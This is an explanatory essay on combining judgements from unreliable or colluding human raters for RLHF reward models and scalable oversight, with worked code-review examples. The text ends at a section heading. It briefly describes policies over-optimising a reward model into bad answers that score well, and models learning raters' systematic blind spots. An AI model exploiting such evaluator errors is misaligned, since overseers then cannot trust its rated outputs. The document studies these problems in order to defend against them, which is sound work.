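# Unreliable human raters and scalable oversight: what robust aggregation can and cannot fix

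## How human judgements train AI systems, and the ways raters fail

Developers train and test AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants partly on human judgement. People called raters compare two answers to the same question, or decide whether a piece of code is good enough to use, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what they liked. Many raters are paid contractors. Some are doctors or programmers hired for their expertise, and ordinary users also act as raters when they say which of two answers they prefer.

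Raters make mistakes, and some of them cheat. Statisticians and computer scientists have long studied how to recover correct answers from unreliable people, mostly on tasks like labelling photographs, where one careful person could label any single item correctly. AI systems now produce work that even a careful rater often cannot check, such as a long program or an argument in a field the rater has never studied. Whether the older results still help depends on what they assume about raters and on how raters go wrong.

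### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-established way to train on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT as standard. The developer first tunes a text-predicting model on about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. Human comparisons are used after this step.

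The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage. The next stage needs far more judgements than raters can supply, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns one number, the reward R, which should be higher for answers that raters tend to prefer.

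The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that is much older than AI chatbots. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength s, and that a rater picks A over B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Writing each strength as e^R turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons.

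In the last step the developer trains the model that wrote the answers, which the literature calls the policy. The policy answers a batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. If training optimizes the score too strongly, the policy produces bad answers that score well.

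The Bradley-Terry formula treats a split vote as noise around a real difference in strength. If 70% of raters prefer a program with a hidden bug to a correct one that looks clumsier, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.85 in favour of the buggy program. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from similar raters would only make that estimate more precise.

Fitting a reward model is one example of an aggregation rule, a procedure that takes many raters' answers and returns a single verdict or score for each item. The simplest such rule is majority voting. Weighted majority voting counts some raters more than others. *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2021) describes a version that weights each vote by the log-odds that the rater is right. One rater who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who disagree with her and are each right 60%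 of the time. The standard reward-model loss has no term for who made a comparison, so a careless rater's choice counts as much as a careful one's.

### When nobody can look up the answer

The usual remedy for bad raters is a gold set, a stock of questions with known answers that a manager uses to find out which raters to trust on the rest. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) pointed out that gold sets break down for requests such as translating a paragraph, which has many equally good answers, and may fail when raters collude. The most demanding AI outputs pose a more basic problem, because nobody knows the answers a gold set would need.

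*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems and funds safety research, defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves. In the setting it describes, an AI model produces text, code or actions, and someone could in theory know the quality of each output, even if no one can see it immediately. The model knows more about the task than the raters and any AI systems that may help them, but developers still use the raters' judgements to align it. AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether or how code will run just by reading it. Most proposed solutions try to reduce the hard judgement to easier ones, for instance by having a person judge a debate between two strong models.

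The assumption of a knowable quality excludes matters of taste, such as tone and format, where the rater's preference is close to being the right answer, and Lambert regards style as a large part of what RLHF teaches. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum whose result is known, developers now train on the outcome of the check. Partly for this reason, RLHF has become a single component of a longer training process. AI-generated preferences do about as well as human ones in academic experiments, but according to Lambert, the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

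In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These tasks fall between matters of taste and problems with checkable answers. A lack of clear criteria doesn't by itself make people's judgements unreliable. Hardly anyone could define what makes a photograph show a bus, for example, yet people recognise buses easily. Deciding what a set of safety experiments implies about a new AI model also lacks clear criteria, but judges are often wrong about it, so their approval does not show that the work is correct.

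Researchers can imitate this situation in the laboratory. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of a design called sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenter picks a task on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants supervise the model as best they can, and only at the end does the experimenter check their results against experts' judgements or an answer key. Once a model outperforms the experts too, this check is no longer available, and the supervisors cannot find out whether they were right.

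### How a code reviewer can be wrong

Suppose an AI system makes changes to a company's software, and the company asks reviewers to approve or reject them. A reviewer near the end of her shift overlooks a loop that runs once too often. Her error is independent because it doesn't change the chance that the next reviewer will miss the loop. When errors are independent, adding reviewers helps. If each reviewer is wrong about one change in ten, a majority vote of three is wrong about roughly 3% of changes.

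Suppose the change is tidy, well commented and passes its tests, but loses data when two customers save at the same moment. Reviewers who only read the code will mostly approve it, all for the same reason. This is a systematic error, and adding reviewers of the same kind would mostly add more approvals. Lambert lists several such errors in ordinary preference data: raters favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and replies that flatter them, and they give too much weight to the opening of an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can also produce systematic errors in scalable oversight. Experts can make such errors too. As Bowkis and colleagues recall, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them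 to abandon the idea.

Some wrong answers come from self-interested reporting rather than mistakes. A reviewer whose pay depends on how many changes she reviews may approve each one after a glance, or ask a chatbot for the verdict. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relayed a report by the news site 404 Media about paid trainers of OpenAI's models who cheated with AI. If many reviewers privately consult the same chatbot, their answers will share its errors, creating a systematic error that nobody planned.

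Colluding raters coordinate their answers, so they can choose where the errors fall, unlike careless raters. For example, five reviewers might agree in a group chat to approve whatever one contractor's AI system produces, or to give identical answers because the company pays a bonus for agreement. Steinhardt and colleagues had more familiar cases in mind, such as students who inflate one another's marks in online courses, and firms that have a motive to post glowing reviews of their own products and hostile reviews of their rivals'.

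The answers alone may not show which of these has happened, because five identical wrong approvals look the same whether the cause was a blind spot, a chatbot or a group chat. A company could prepare for the worst case by assuming that bad raters can answer however they like, as Steinhardt and colleagues do in their analysis, but it then needs more information to decide which of the rival groups of raters to trust. Steinhardt and colleagues use the manager's own ratings of a small number of items, which may be noisy but have to match the true quality on average. A trusted check is a costly judgement that the manager can take as correct.

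### The quantities in the theorems

Theorems about raters replace such stories with a few numbers. The right-hand column below gives each one an invented value for the software company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Code-review example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of raters | 200 reviewers |
| M | number of items | 10,000 code changes |
| r | number of items each rater judges | 150 |
| α | reliable fraction: the share of raters whose judgements track the truth apart from independent mistakes | 0.7, or 140 reviewers |
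| p | rater error rate: the chance that a reliable rater gets a single judgement wrong | 0.1 |
| k | number of trusted checks available | 50 changes that senior engineers run and test in full |
| ε | tolerance: the share of wrong answers, or the loss of quality, that a guarantee allows | 0.05, or 500 wrong verdicts |

Each change receives Nr/M = 3 reviews. If the company assigns reviewers at random, at least two of the three will come from the unreliable group on roughly one change in five, even though that group is only 30% of the workforce. A large majority of reliable reviewers across the company therefore does not guarantee a reliable majority on each change.

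Steinhardt and colleagues call raters reliable if they agree with the manager on average and their errors are independent. Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, so long as they put the items in roughly the same order. Even an honest, diligent reviewer fails this definition on changes that contain the simultaneous-save bug if she cannot see it. If none of the 200 reviewers can see the bug, α is zero on those changes.

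### Good raters, or good answers

"Partly reliable" can therefore describe two different workforces. In one, some reviewers are good at everything and the rest are bad at everything, and the manager's job is to find the good ones. Most of the theory is about this case. In its simplest form, the most widely studied model, named after the statisticians Dawid and Skene, gives each rater a single skill level, the chance of being right on any item. Real raters sometimes fit this pattern. Bowman and colleagues had an answer key, so they could see that in each of the two groups of five they recruited, one person working without AI help far outscored the other four: 84% against 57% on exam questions, and 89% against 49% on questions about long stories under a time limit.

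In some workforces, every rater is good on some types of question and worse on others. Kim and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to classify pictures of athletes from four sports and pictures from films in four genres. The same worker's accuracy varied widely with the type of picture. Someone who knows nothing about baseball may be excellent on football, so a single skill level would misstate her accuracy on both. Their model instead sorts raters and items into types and lets the chance of a right answer depend on the combination of rater type and item type.

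A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease and still be sure that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to estimate an AI system's accuracy from this kind of knowledge. For each multiple-choice question, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer. Most replies are "no". With four options, if the AI system avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of the questions with a "no" reply, its estimated accuracy is 3q − 2, so a q of 90% gives an accuracy of 70%. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many "no" labels as full answers for the same precision. It also needs a specialist for every option, and every specialist must be right about her own field.

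Dividing the work by expertise solves only part of the problem, because it requires someone who is good at each question. Kim and colleagues still assume that raters' errors are independent and that no rater does worse than a coin toss on any type of item, so their model does not cover a bug that almost every reviewer approves.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones, rather than assuming that some fraction of raters is reliable. Repeating a question averages out random errors but not these systematic ones, so a method has to reach its conclusion through different questions. A reader asked below the post how anyone could measure ε without the true answers. One suggestion in reply was to spend more on a sample of questions,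 using larger teams and more expert time, and compare the results. Another was to require robustness to an increasingly large ε until the AI system stops making progress on its task, then lower ε slightly. The second procedure bases ε on how much robustness the system can have while still making progress, so the raters' actual share of errors could be higher.

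## Theory when most raters are honest

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that still underlies most arguments for asking many people instead of one. It applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one. The chance that the majority is correct then rises towards 100% as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct ones settles near the coin's bias, which is above one half.

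If 25 independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the binomial formula gives a chance of just over 98% that a majority (at least 13) are right.

If seven of the 25 raters always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only 53% of the time, because at least 13 of the other 18 must vote correctly. A single honest rater would do better. Replacing one more honest rater with one who always votes wrong lowers the majority's accuracy to 39%. If the seven voted at random instead, the majority would still be right about 93% of the time, so most of the damage comes from their being consistently wrong.

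Hiring more people in the same proportions hardly helps. The expected share of correct votes is 0.72 × 0.7, or 50.4%, so the majority of a big enough crowd would almost always be right, but with 2,500 raters, 700 of them saboteurs, the majority is right only about 69% of the time. Majority voting fails once saboteurs exceed 29% of the crowd if honest raters are right 70% of the time, or 44% if they are right 90% of the time.

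But counting every vote equally wastes information. A manager who knew which seven raters were always wrong could reverse their answers and never make a mistake. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) points out that the only useless rater is one who is right exactly half the time. It is hard, however, to find out how accurate each rater is without an answer key.

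### Estimating the raters and the answers together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in patient records, which contain errors even though nobody can look up the patient's true response. Their method gives each rater an error table, which lists how often she gives each possible reply for each possible true answer. A code reviewer's table has one row for sound changes and one for buggy changes. The method then alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the answers, in a loop that statisticians call expectation-maximisation, or EM:

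1. Guess the labels. Each item starts with a probability for each answer, for instance the share of raters who gave it.
2. Estimate the error tables. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each rater gave each reply on each kind of item. A change that is 75% likely to be buggy counts as three quarters of a buggy change and one quarter of a sound one. The same count shows how common each kind is.
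3. Reweight. For each item and each possible answer, multiply how common the answer is by the probabilities, read from the tables, of the replies the raters gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

Suppose one change in five is buggy. Ann and Ben approve 98% of sound changes but 80% of buggy ones, while Cara approves 95% of sound changes and only 10% of buggy ones. Now suppose Ann and Ben approve a change and Cara rejects it. If the change is sound, the product in step 3 is 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.038. If it is buggy, the product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.115. The change is therefore 75% likely to be buggy, even though two of the three raters approved it.

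The only evidence against Ann is that she keeps approving changes that most of her colleagues reject. This is good evidence only if the raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, an assumption the whole method depends on.

Where the assumption holds, the method works very well. Gao and Zhou studied the version with a single skill level per rater, known as the one-coin model. They proved that the share of wrong labels is at most

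exp(−N × v / 2), where v is the average of (2a − 1)² over all raters

and a is a rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.64 to that average, as much as four raters who are right 70% of the time, and a coin-tosser contributes nothing. The proof supposes that every rater judges every item, that items far outnumber raters and that one of the two answers is more common than the other. Gao and Zhou also constructed a crowd made up mostly of coin-tossers, in which majority voting never converges on the truth while the error of the Dawid-Skene method still shrinks exponentially.

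The gains on real data are smaller. A survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, gives error rates for three sets of labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best method compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (text retrieval) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.2% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
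| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% | 7.1% |

Every method got nearly a third or more of the TREC labels wrong. One algorithm used a cruder model, in which each rater either always answers correctly or always guesses. It got 52% of the labels wrong, far more than plain voting did.

### How the Dawid-Skene method fails

The loop finds only the best fit near its starting point, so a bad first guess can lead to a poor answer. An estimated accuracy of exactly 0% or 100% never changes again, so Gao and Zhou keep their estimates slightly away from both ends. A good first guess solves most of this problem. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) takes its first guess from statistics of the raters' joint answers, and one round of the loop then reaches the best possible error rate.

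A worse problem is that every set of answers has a mirror-image explanation. If all the labels are swapped and each rater who is right 70% of the time becomes one who is right 30% of the time, the recorded answers are exactly as probable as before. Gao and Zhou choose between the two explanations by assuming that the raters' average accuracy is above one half. In the crowd of 25 with eight saboteurs who always answer wrongly, the average is 17 × 0.7 / 25, or 47.6%. The rule would therefore pick the mirror image, treating the saboteurs as perfect experts and getting almost every label wrong, whereas plain voting still got 39% right.

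The Dawid-Skene model may also be false. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that it fails to reproduce the patterns in real rating data, and that this biases whatever a developer trains on the results. They add item features to the model, including difficulty and how easily a rater can guess the answer. When some items are hard for everybody, errors cluster on them, and the original model wrongly treats the raters' agreement as accuracy. Difficulty terms help with items that leave raters unsure, but not with an item on which 80% of raters confidently choose the wrong answer, because from the answers alone it looks just like an easy item with the opposite label.

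Raters can also give similar answers because they had the same training. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method that sorts raters into groups by how their answers correlate, estimates one collective answer per group, and then combines the groups' answers. In a simulation, it beat methods that ignored the groups. It still requires the groups to err independently of one another, so it doesn't help when they all share a blind spot.

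Gao and Zhou found that majority voting is more robust than the Dawid-Skene method when the assumed model of rater errors is wrong. A company that knows little about how its reviewers fail may therefore get worse results from the more sophisticated method.

### Adversaries below one half

Saboteurs who always vote wrong are an easy case, because they have the same error rate on every item, as the one-coin model assumes. Colluding reviewers could break that assumption by judging most changes carefully but approving anything from one contractor. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows for such behaviour from almost half of the raters. It requires at least N/2 + 2 of the N raters to be honest, meaning that they follow the one-coin model with an error rate below one half. The rest, called adversaries, may err on any items and coordinate perfectly through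 a shared rule, but each must choose an answer from the item alone, without seeing other people's answers.

The method starts from how often two raters agree. For raters j and k with error rates p_j and p_k,

chance of agreement = 1 − p_j − p_k + 2 p_j p_k + 2 Cov(j, k).

The covariance term is positive when the two tend to fail on the same items. It is zero whenever one of them is honest, since an honest rater's chance of error is the same everywhere. Write d = 1 − 2p for a rater's edge over guessing, and the formula for such a pair shrinks to

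2 × (chance of agreement) − 1 = d_j × d_k.

With three honest raters, the rates at which each pair agrees are enough to solve for all three edges. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of each pair's edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the square of rater 1's edge is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.64. Her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same arithmetic gives accuracies of 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

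Nobody knows which three raters are honest, so the algorithm tries many triples. For each triple, it assumes all three are honest, calculates everyone else's error rate and covariances, and checks whether at least N/2 + 2 raters have an error rate below one half and no covariance with anybody. Only one solution can pass this check exactly. With 200 raters, for example, any two groups of 102 share at least four members, and any three of those four are enough to determine everyone's error rate. Because more than half of the raters are honest, about 35 random triples will include at least one with three honest raters with 99% probability.

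This rule works for the crowd on which the average-accuracy rule failed. It requires at least 15 honest raters out of 25, and the crowd has 17. The mirror image fails the check because it has only eight "experts".

If every measured agreement rate is within β of its true value, every estimated error rate is guaranteed to be within C × β^(1/4) of the truth, where C depends on how bad the honest raters may be. Because of the fourth root, a tight bound requires very precise agreement rates, which take many judgments to measure. In the code-review example, 200 reviewers each judge 150 of 10,000 changes, so two reviewers have only about two changes in common. To get all agreement rates within 0.05 with 95% confidence, Kleindessner and Awasthi's bound requires about 2,900 common changes per pair, so each reviewer would have to judge more than half of all the changes. Even then, β^(1/4) is 0.47,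 so the bound on an error rate is very loose. Their algorithm did clearly better than its rivals in experiments with adversaries, so the worst-case bound probably understates how well it works in practice.

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) addresses the case where most pairs of raters have no items in common. It uses the same products d_j × d_k. The algorithm estimates a rater's edge once from each other rater who shares enough items with her, by dividing the pair's measured product by the other rater's own estimated edge. An estimate from an adversary can take any value, so the algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest estimates and averages the rest. It repeats this for every rater until the results converge. If at most F of the raters who share enough items with her are adversaries, any false estimate that remains lies between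 two honest ones and can't move the average far.

Ma and Olshevsky proved exactly when this recovers the honest raters' skills. Their condition applies to a network that links raters with enough items in common. For any two non-overlapping groups in the network, at least one group must have a member with 2F + 1 or more links to raters outside that group. A cluster of raters who share items mostly with one another can break this condition, and a few well-placed adversaries could then mislead the algorithm about everyone in the cluster.

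If the company assigns work at random, the theorem's guarantee holds when up to about 1 / (2 log log N) of the N raters are adversaries. This limit shrinks as N grows, so any fixed share of adversaries, however small, exceeds it once the crowd is large enough. But the limit shrinks so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion raters.

The algorithm did much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Ma and Olshevsky planted corrupted workers in 17 public datasets and compared the algorithm with twelve other methods. It performed best on 16 of the datasets, and on the large ones it was the only method that worked well when about half the workers were corrupt. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers were unreliable. The most damaging adversaries were highly dependent on one another, occupied central places in the network and gave the right answer some of the time, though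 less than half.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose 200 reviewers fall into two camps of 100. Camp A's answers look like those of honest raters who make occasional independent mistakes about one set of true labels. Camp B's answers look the same, but for a different set of labels. Either camp could be the honest one, with the other colluding to imitate an honest crowd. The recorded answers are equally probable in both cases, no matter how many items the reviewers label. Any rule that uses only those answers, however sophisticated, therefore gives the same verdict in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them on the items where the camps disagree.

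Kleindessner and Awasthi give a version of this in which every rater, including the colluders, is right more than half the time. When exactly half the raters are honest, two different assignments of skill fit the same agreement rates, with a different half of the raters being competent in each.

The limit applies only in the worst case, and only when the manager has nothing but the answers. Nine raters who answer at random for every expert do much less harm, because they don't agree on a rival set of labels. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) puts the number of adversaries that a method could tolerate in principle at N − K², where N is the number of raters and K is the number of possible answers. For approve-or-reject questions, that would be 196 of 200 reviewers. How many a real method can handle depends on the extra information it has. This might be a few trusted checks, which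 can help even when most raters are bad, or raters' predictions of one another's answers, which can be used to find the "surprisingly popular" answer.

"Honest" has a narrow meaning in these theorems. In Kleindessner and Awasthi's proof, even a conscientious reviewer counts as an adversary if her accuracy varies with the type of change. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if most reviewers miss the simultaneous-save bug, even if nobody has cheated.

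### Errors that honest raters share

Votes can be correlated even when people vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that act on many voters at once, such as the same misleading witness, the same professional training or a hot, noisy room. One voter's error makes it more likely that such a cause is present, and therefore that other voters are wrong too.

A short calculation shows what this costs. Score each of N raters 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, let each score have variance s², and let every pair of scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the average score has N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of ρs², all divided by N²:

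variance = s² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

With n independent raters the variance would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance as the real crowd's average. As the number of real raters, N, grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors.

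| Correlation ρ | 5 raters | 25 raters | 200 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 20.2 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.2, no crowd is worth more than five independent raters, and the first 25 people already provide most of that.

The formula describes how steady the average is, but the accuracy of a majority vote can differ from what that suggests, because its ceiling depends on what the raters have in common. Suppose that on one item in five all raters copy a single person who is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they judge independently with the same accuracy. The correlation is 0.2, yet the majority vote of a huge crowd is right on 94% of items, compared with 84% for five independent raters.

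A later jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dietrich and Spiekermann, shows where that ceiling lies. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences the voters together, including any misleading evidence. But on items where the evidence misleads, each voter is more often wrong than right, so Condorcet's other assumption fails. The theorem replaces it with a weaker assumption, that favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches the share of items on which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share on which it points neither way.

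Suppose 90% of the software company's changes are ordinary, and each reviewer judges them correctly 80% of the time. The other 10% contain the simultaneous-save bug, and each reviewer judges those correctly 20% of the time. One reviewer would be right on 74% of changes. An unlimited number of reviewers, taken together, would be right on 90%, but they would approve practically every change that contains the bug. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is only about 0.17.

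The company would struggle to measure that correlation without an answer key, because high agreement can come from shared mistakes as well as from accuracy.

### Whether biased ratings matter much

If aggregation leaves shared errors in place, the harm depends on what a model learns from them. Optimists point out that neural networks can learn from very noisy labels. On handwritten digits, a network can learn well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct digit stays slightly more common than the most common wrong digit. For example, if the noise is spread evenly over the ten digits, 21 labels for pictures of a seven will include about three sevens and two of each other digit. Over thousands of pictures, that small lead is easy to detect. Optimists therefore expect somewhat biased human ratings to make an AI system only somewhat worse.

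Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be lethal by default, has argued that human errors don't fit this comparison because they are regular and a short description can capture them. A network trained to predict ratings therefore predicts better if it learns the mistakes too, and it ends up with an accurate model of what raters approve.

The two positions assume different things about noise. The optimists assume that the correct label is the most common one on every kind of item that a network can recognise, though its lead may be very small and the noise may vary between kinds. Yudkowsky assumes that the wrong label is the most common one on at least one such kind, which may be rare.

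We can't tell from the average error rate which assumption holds. Suppose reviewers give the wrong verdict on 33% of changes, at random. With enough data, a network that learns the more common verdict for each kind of change will make almost no mistakes. Now suppose 5% of changes contain the simultaneous-save bug, and reviewers approve 90% of those but are wrong at random on 30% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 33%. The network will still make almost no mistakes on the other changes, but it will approve every change that contains the bug.

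Comparisons between answers work the same way. If raters prefer the better answer 90% of the time and recording errors then flip 30% of the records at random, the better answer still wins 66% of recorded comparisons. The reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66 but keeps its sign, and a developer who knows the flip rate can correct the training loss for it. A preference for long answers, however, can reverse the sign. If length adds 0.5 to an answer's apparent reward, a longer but worse answer beats a shorter, better one whenever the real gap is smaller than 0.5.

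The biases Lambert lists in ordinary preference data (length, formatting, flattery) can each be described in a few words, so at least part of real human feedback fits Yudkowsky's assumption. Yudkowsky's conclusion that such errors are fatal needs the further premise that training pushes a system towards the outputs that raters misjudge.

A network may not learn every exception in its data. If only a few of the recorded comparisons involve the simultaneous-save bug, the network may apply what it has learned from other bugs, that losing customers' data is bad, and score the buggy change more accurately than the raters did. This protection weakens as the developer collects more ratings, because each additional approval of a change with the bug is further evidence that raters like such changes.

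## Theory when most raters may be dishonest

Suppose only 50 of the software company's 200 reviewers are honest, so α is 0.25, and the other 150 form three gangs of 50. Each gang agrees on a secret reshuffling of the 10,000 changes, which assigns every change another change as its stand-in. When a gang member judges a change, he reports what an honest reviewer would have said about the stand-in, including the occasional mistake.

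Each gang now approves as many changes as the honest group does, and its members agree with one another just as often. Their apparent mistakes also look independent. As with two equal camps, the manager can't tell from the answers alone which group is honest. Steinhardt and colleagues use this symmetry to explain why she has to add some ratings of her own.

Raters who cheat to save effort are unlikely to use this attack, because the colluders have to do all the work of honest reviewing and then disguise it. But a theorem that assumes nothing about the bad raters has to cover this case too.

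A few trusted checks can distinguish the honest group from the gangs. If one change in ten is buggy, a gang's reshuffled verdicts are wrong on about 18% of changes (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If every group has covered the same 40 randomly chosen changes and senior engineers test them in full, the engineers should expect about seven errors in each gang's majority verdicts and almost none in the honest group's.

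### Finding the large groups in a nearly empty table

Steinhardt and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. A manager wants the best fraction β of a large collection of M items, for instance the best tenth (β = 0.1) of the examples that people have written for a training set. The algorithm should return βM items whose average quality, on the manager's scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the best possible selection.

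The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. If every cell were full, the manager's job would be easy. Reliable raters put roughly the same items at the top, so their rows would be similar and they would form a group of at least αN raters. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, or four if α is 0.25. The manager could ignore smaller groups, compare each large group's favourites with a few ratings of her own, and keep the best list.

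In practice the table is almost empty. If two raters each judge 150 items out of a million, they share about 0.02 items on average, so comparing raters in pairs won't work and the algorithm has to use the pattern of the whole table.

It does so by filling in a second table of the same shape, in which a 1 marks an item as one of that rater's favourites and a 0 marks the rest (fractions are allowed). It chooses the marks to maximise

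the sum over all cells of rating × mark,

counting a missing rating as zero. Without further limits, each row would simply mark the few items that its rater happened to score highly, which tells the manager nothing about the items the rater never saw. The algorithm therefore imposes a limit on how varied the rows may be.

The natural measure of variety is the table's rank, the smallest number of basic rows that can be scaled and added to build every row. A table of identical rows has rank one, while a table of a thousand raters who answer at random has a rank of about a thousand. Limiting the rank directly is too hard computationally, so the algorithm limits a smoother substitute called the nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values). This limit forces the algorithm to fill in most of a rater's row from other raters whose scattered ratings fit hers, so the reliable raters fill in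 one another's gaps.

The honest raters' own block of favourites has a nuclear norm of √(αβNM). Colluders can produce reshuffled copies of that block until there are 1/α of them in all, so the limit has to be at least 1/α times as large, or the honest block might not fit. Steinhardt and colleagues set it at

(2 / (αε)) × √(αβNM).

The researchers needed the extra factor of 2/ε to bound the colluders' influence, and they did not know whether a better proof could avoid it. Colluders can affect the honest rows only by taking up room under the limit that all rows share. The proof's central lemma shows that, with enough ratings, this has little effect on the honest rows.

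The algorithm also allows each row at most βM marks. This blocks a cruder attack in which a spammer gives top scores to a random half of the items. Without the limit, when only a tenth of the items are good, her row would add more to the total than an honest row, relative to the room it takes up.

The manager rates k randomly chosen items after everyone else has finished, so the colluders can't adapt to her choices. The algorithm scores each row by adding up the manager's ratings of the items the row marks, then averages the αN rows with the highest scores. A random draw turns the average into a definite list of items. The method can find good items without deciding who is honest. Some of the rows it keeps may belong to colluders, but this does no harm, because a row scores well only if it marks items the manager likes.

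### What "independent of N" costs

With as many raters as items, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the method succeeds with 99% probability given

r = 1 / (βα³ε⁴) ratings per rater and k = 1 / (βε²) trusted checks.

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd or the collection, a result that Steinhardt and colleagues call surprising. Both can still be very large:

| Reliable fraction α | Share wanted β | Tolerance ε | Ratings per rater | Trusted checks |
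|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50,000 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6,400,000 | 1,000 |

At one minute per rating, 800,000 ratings would take each rater nearly seven years of full-time work. Many collections also have fewer items than that. With 10,000 code changes, each reviewer would run out of changes to judge long before reaching 800,000 ratings. If there are more items than raters, the requirement rises by a factor of M/N, which is 50 in the code-review example.

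The number of ratings needed may be far lower. Steinhardt and colleagues think their bound on ratings is probably not the best possible, and they hoped, by loose analogy with related problems, for something like log(1/α) / (min(α, β) × ε²). For α = 0.5 and β = ε = 0.1, that would be about 700 ratings per rater, again ignoring constants.

There is much less room to reduce the number of checks, because every method needs on the order of 1/(βε²) of them when α is no larger than β. If two candidate lists differ in average quality by ε and the manager's ratings are noisy, telling the lists apart is like telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by ε, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. Only a share β of randomly chosen checks lands on any one list, so she needs 1/β times as many.

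### Returning several answers

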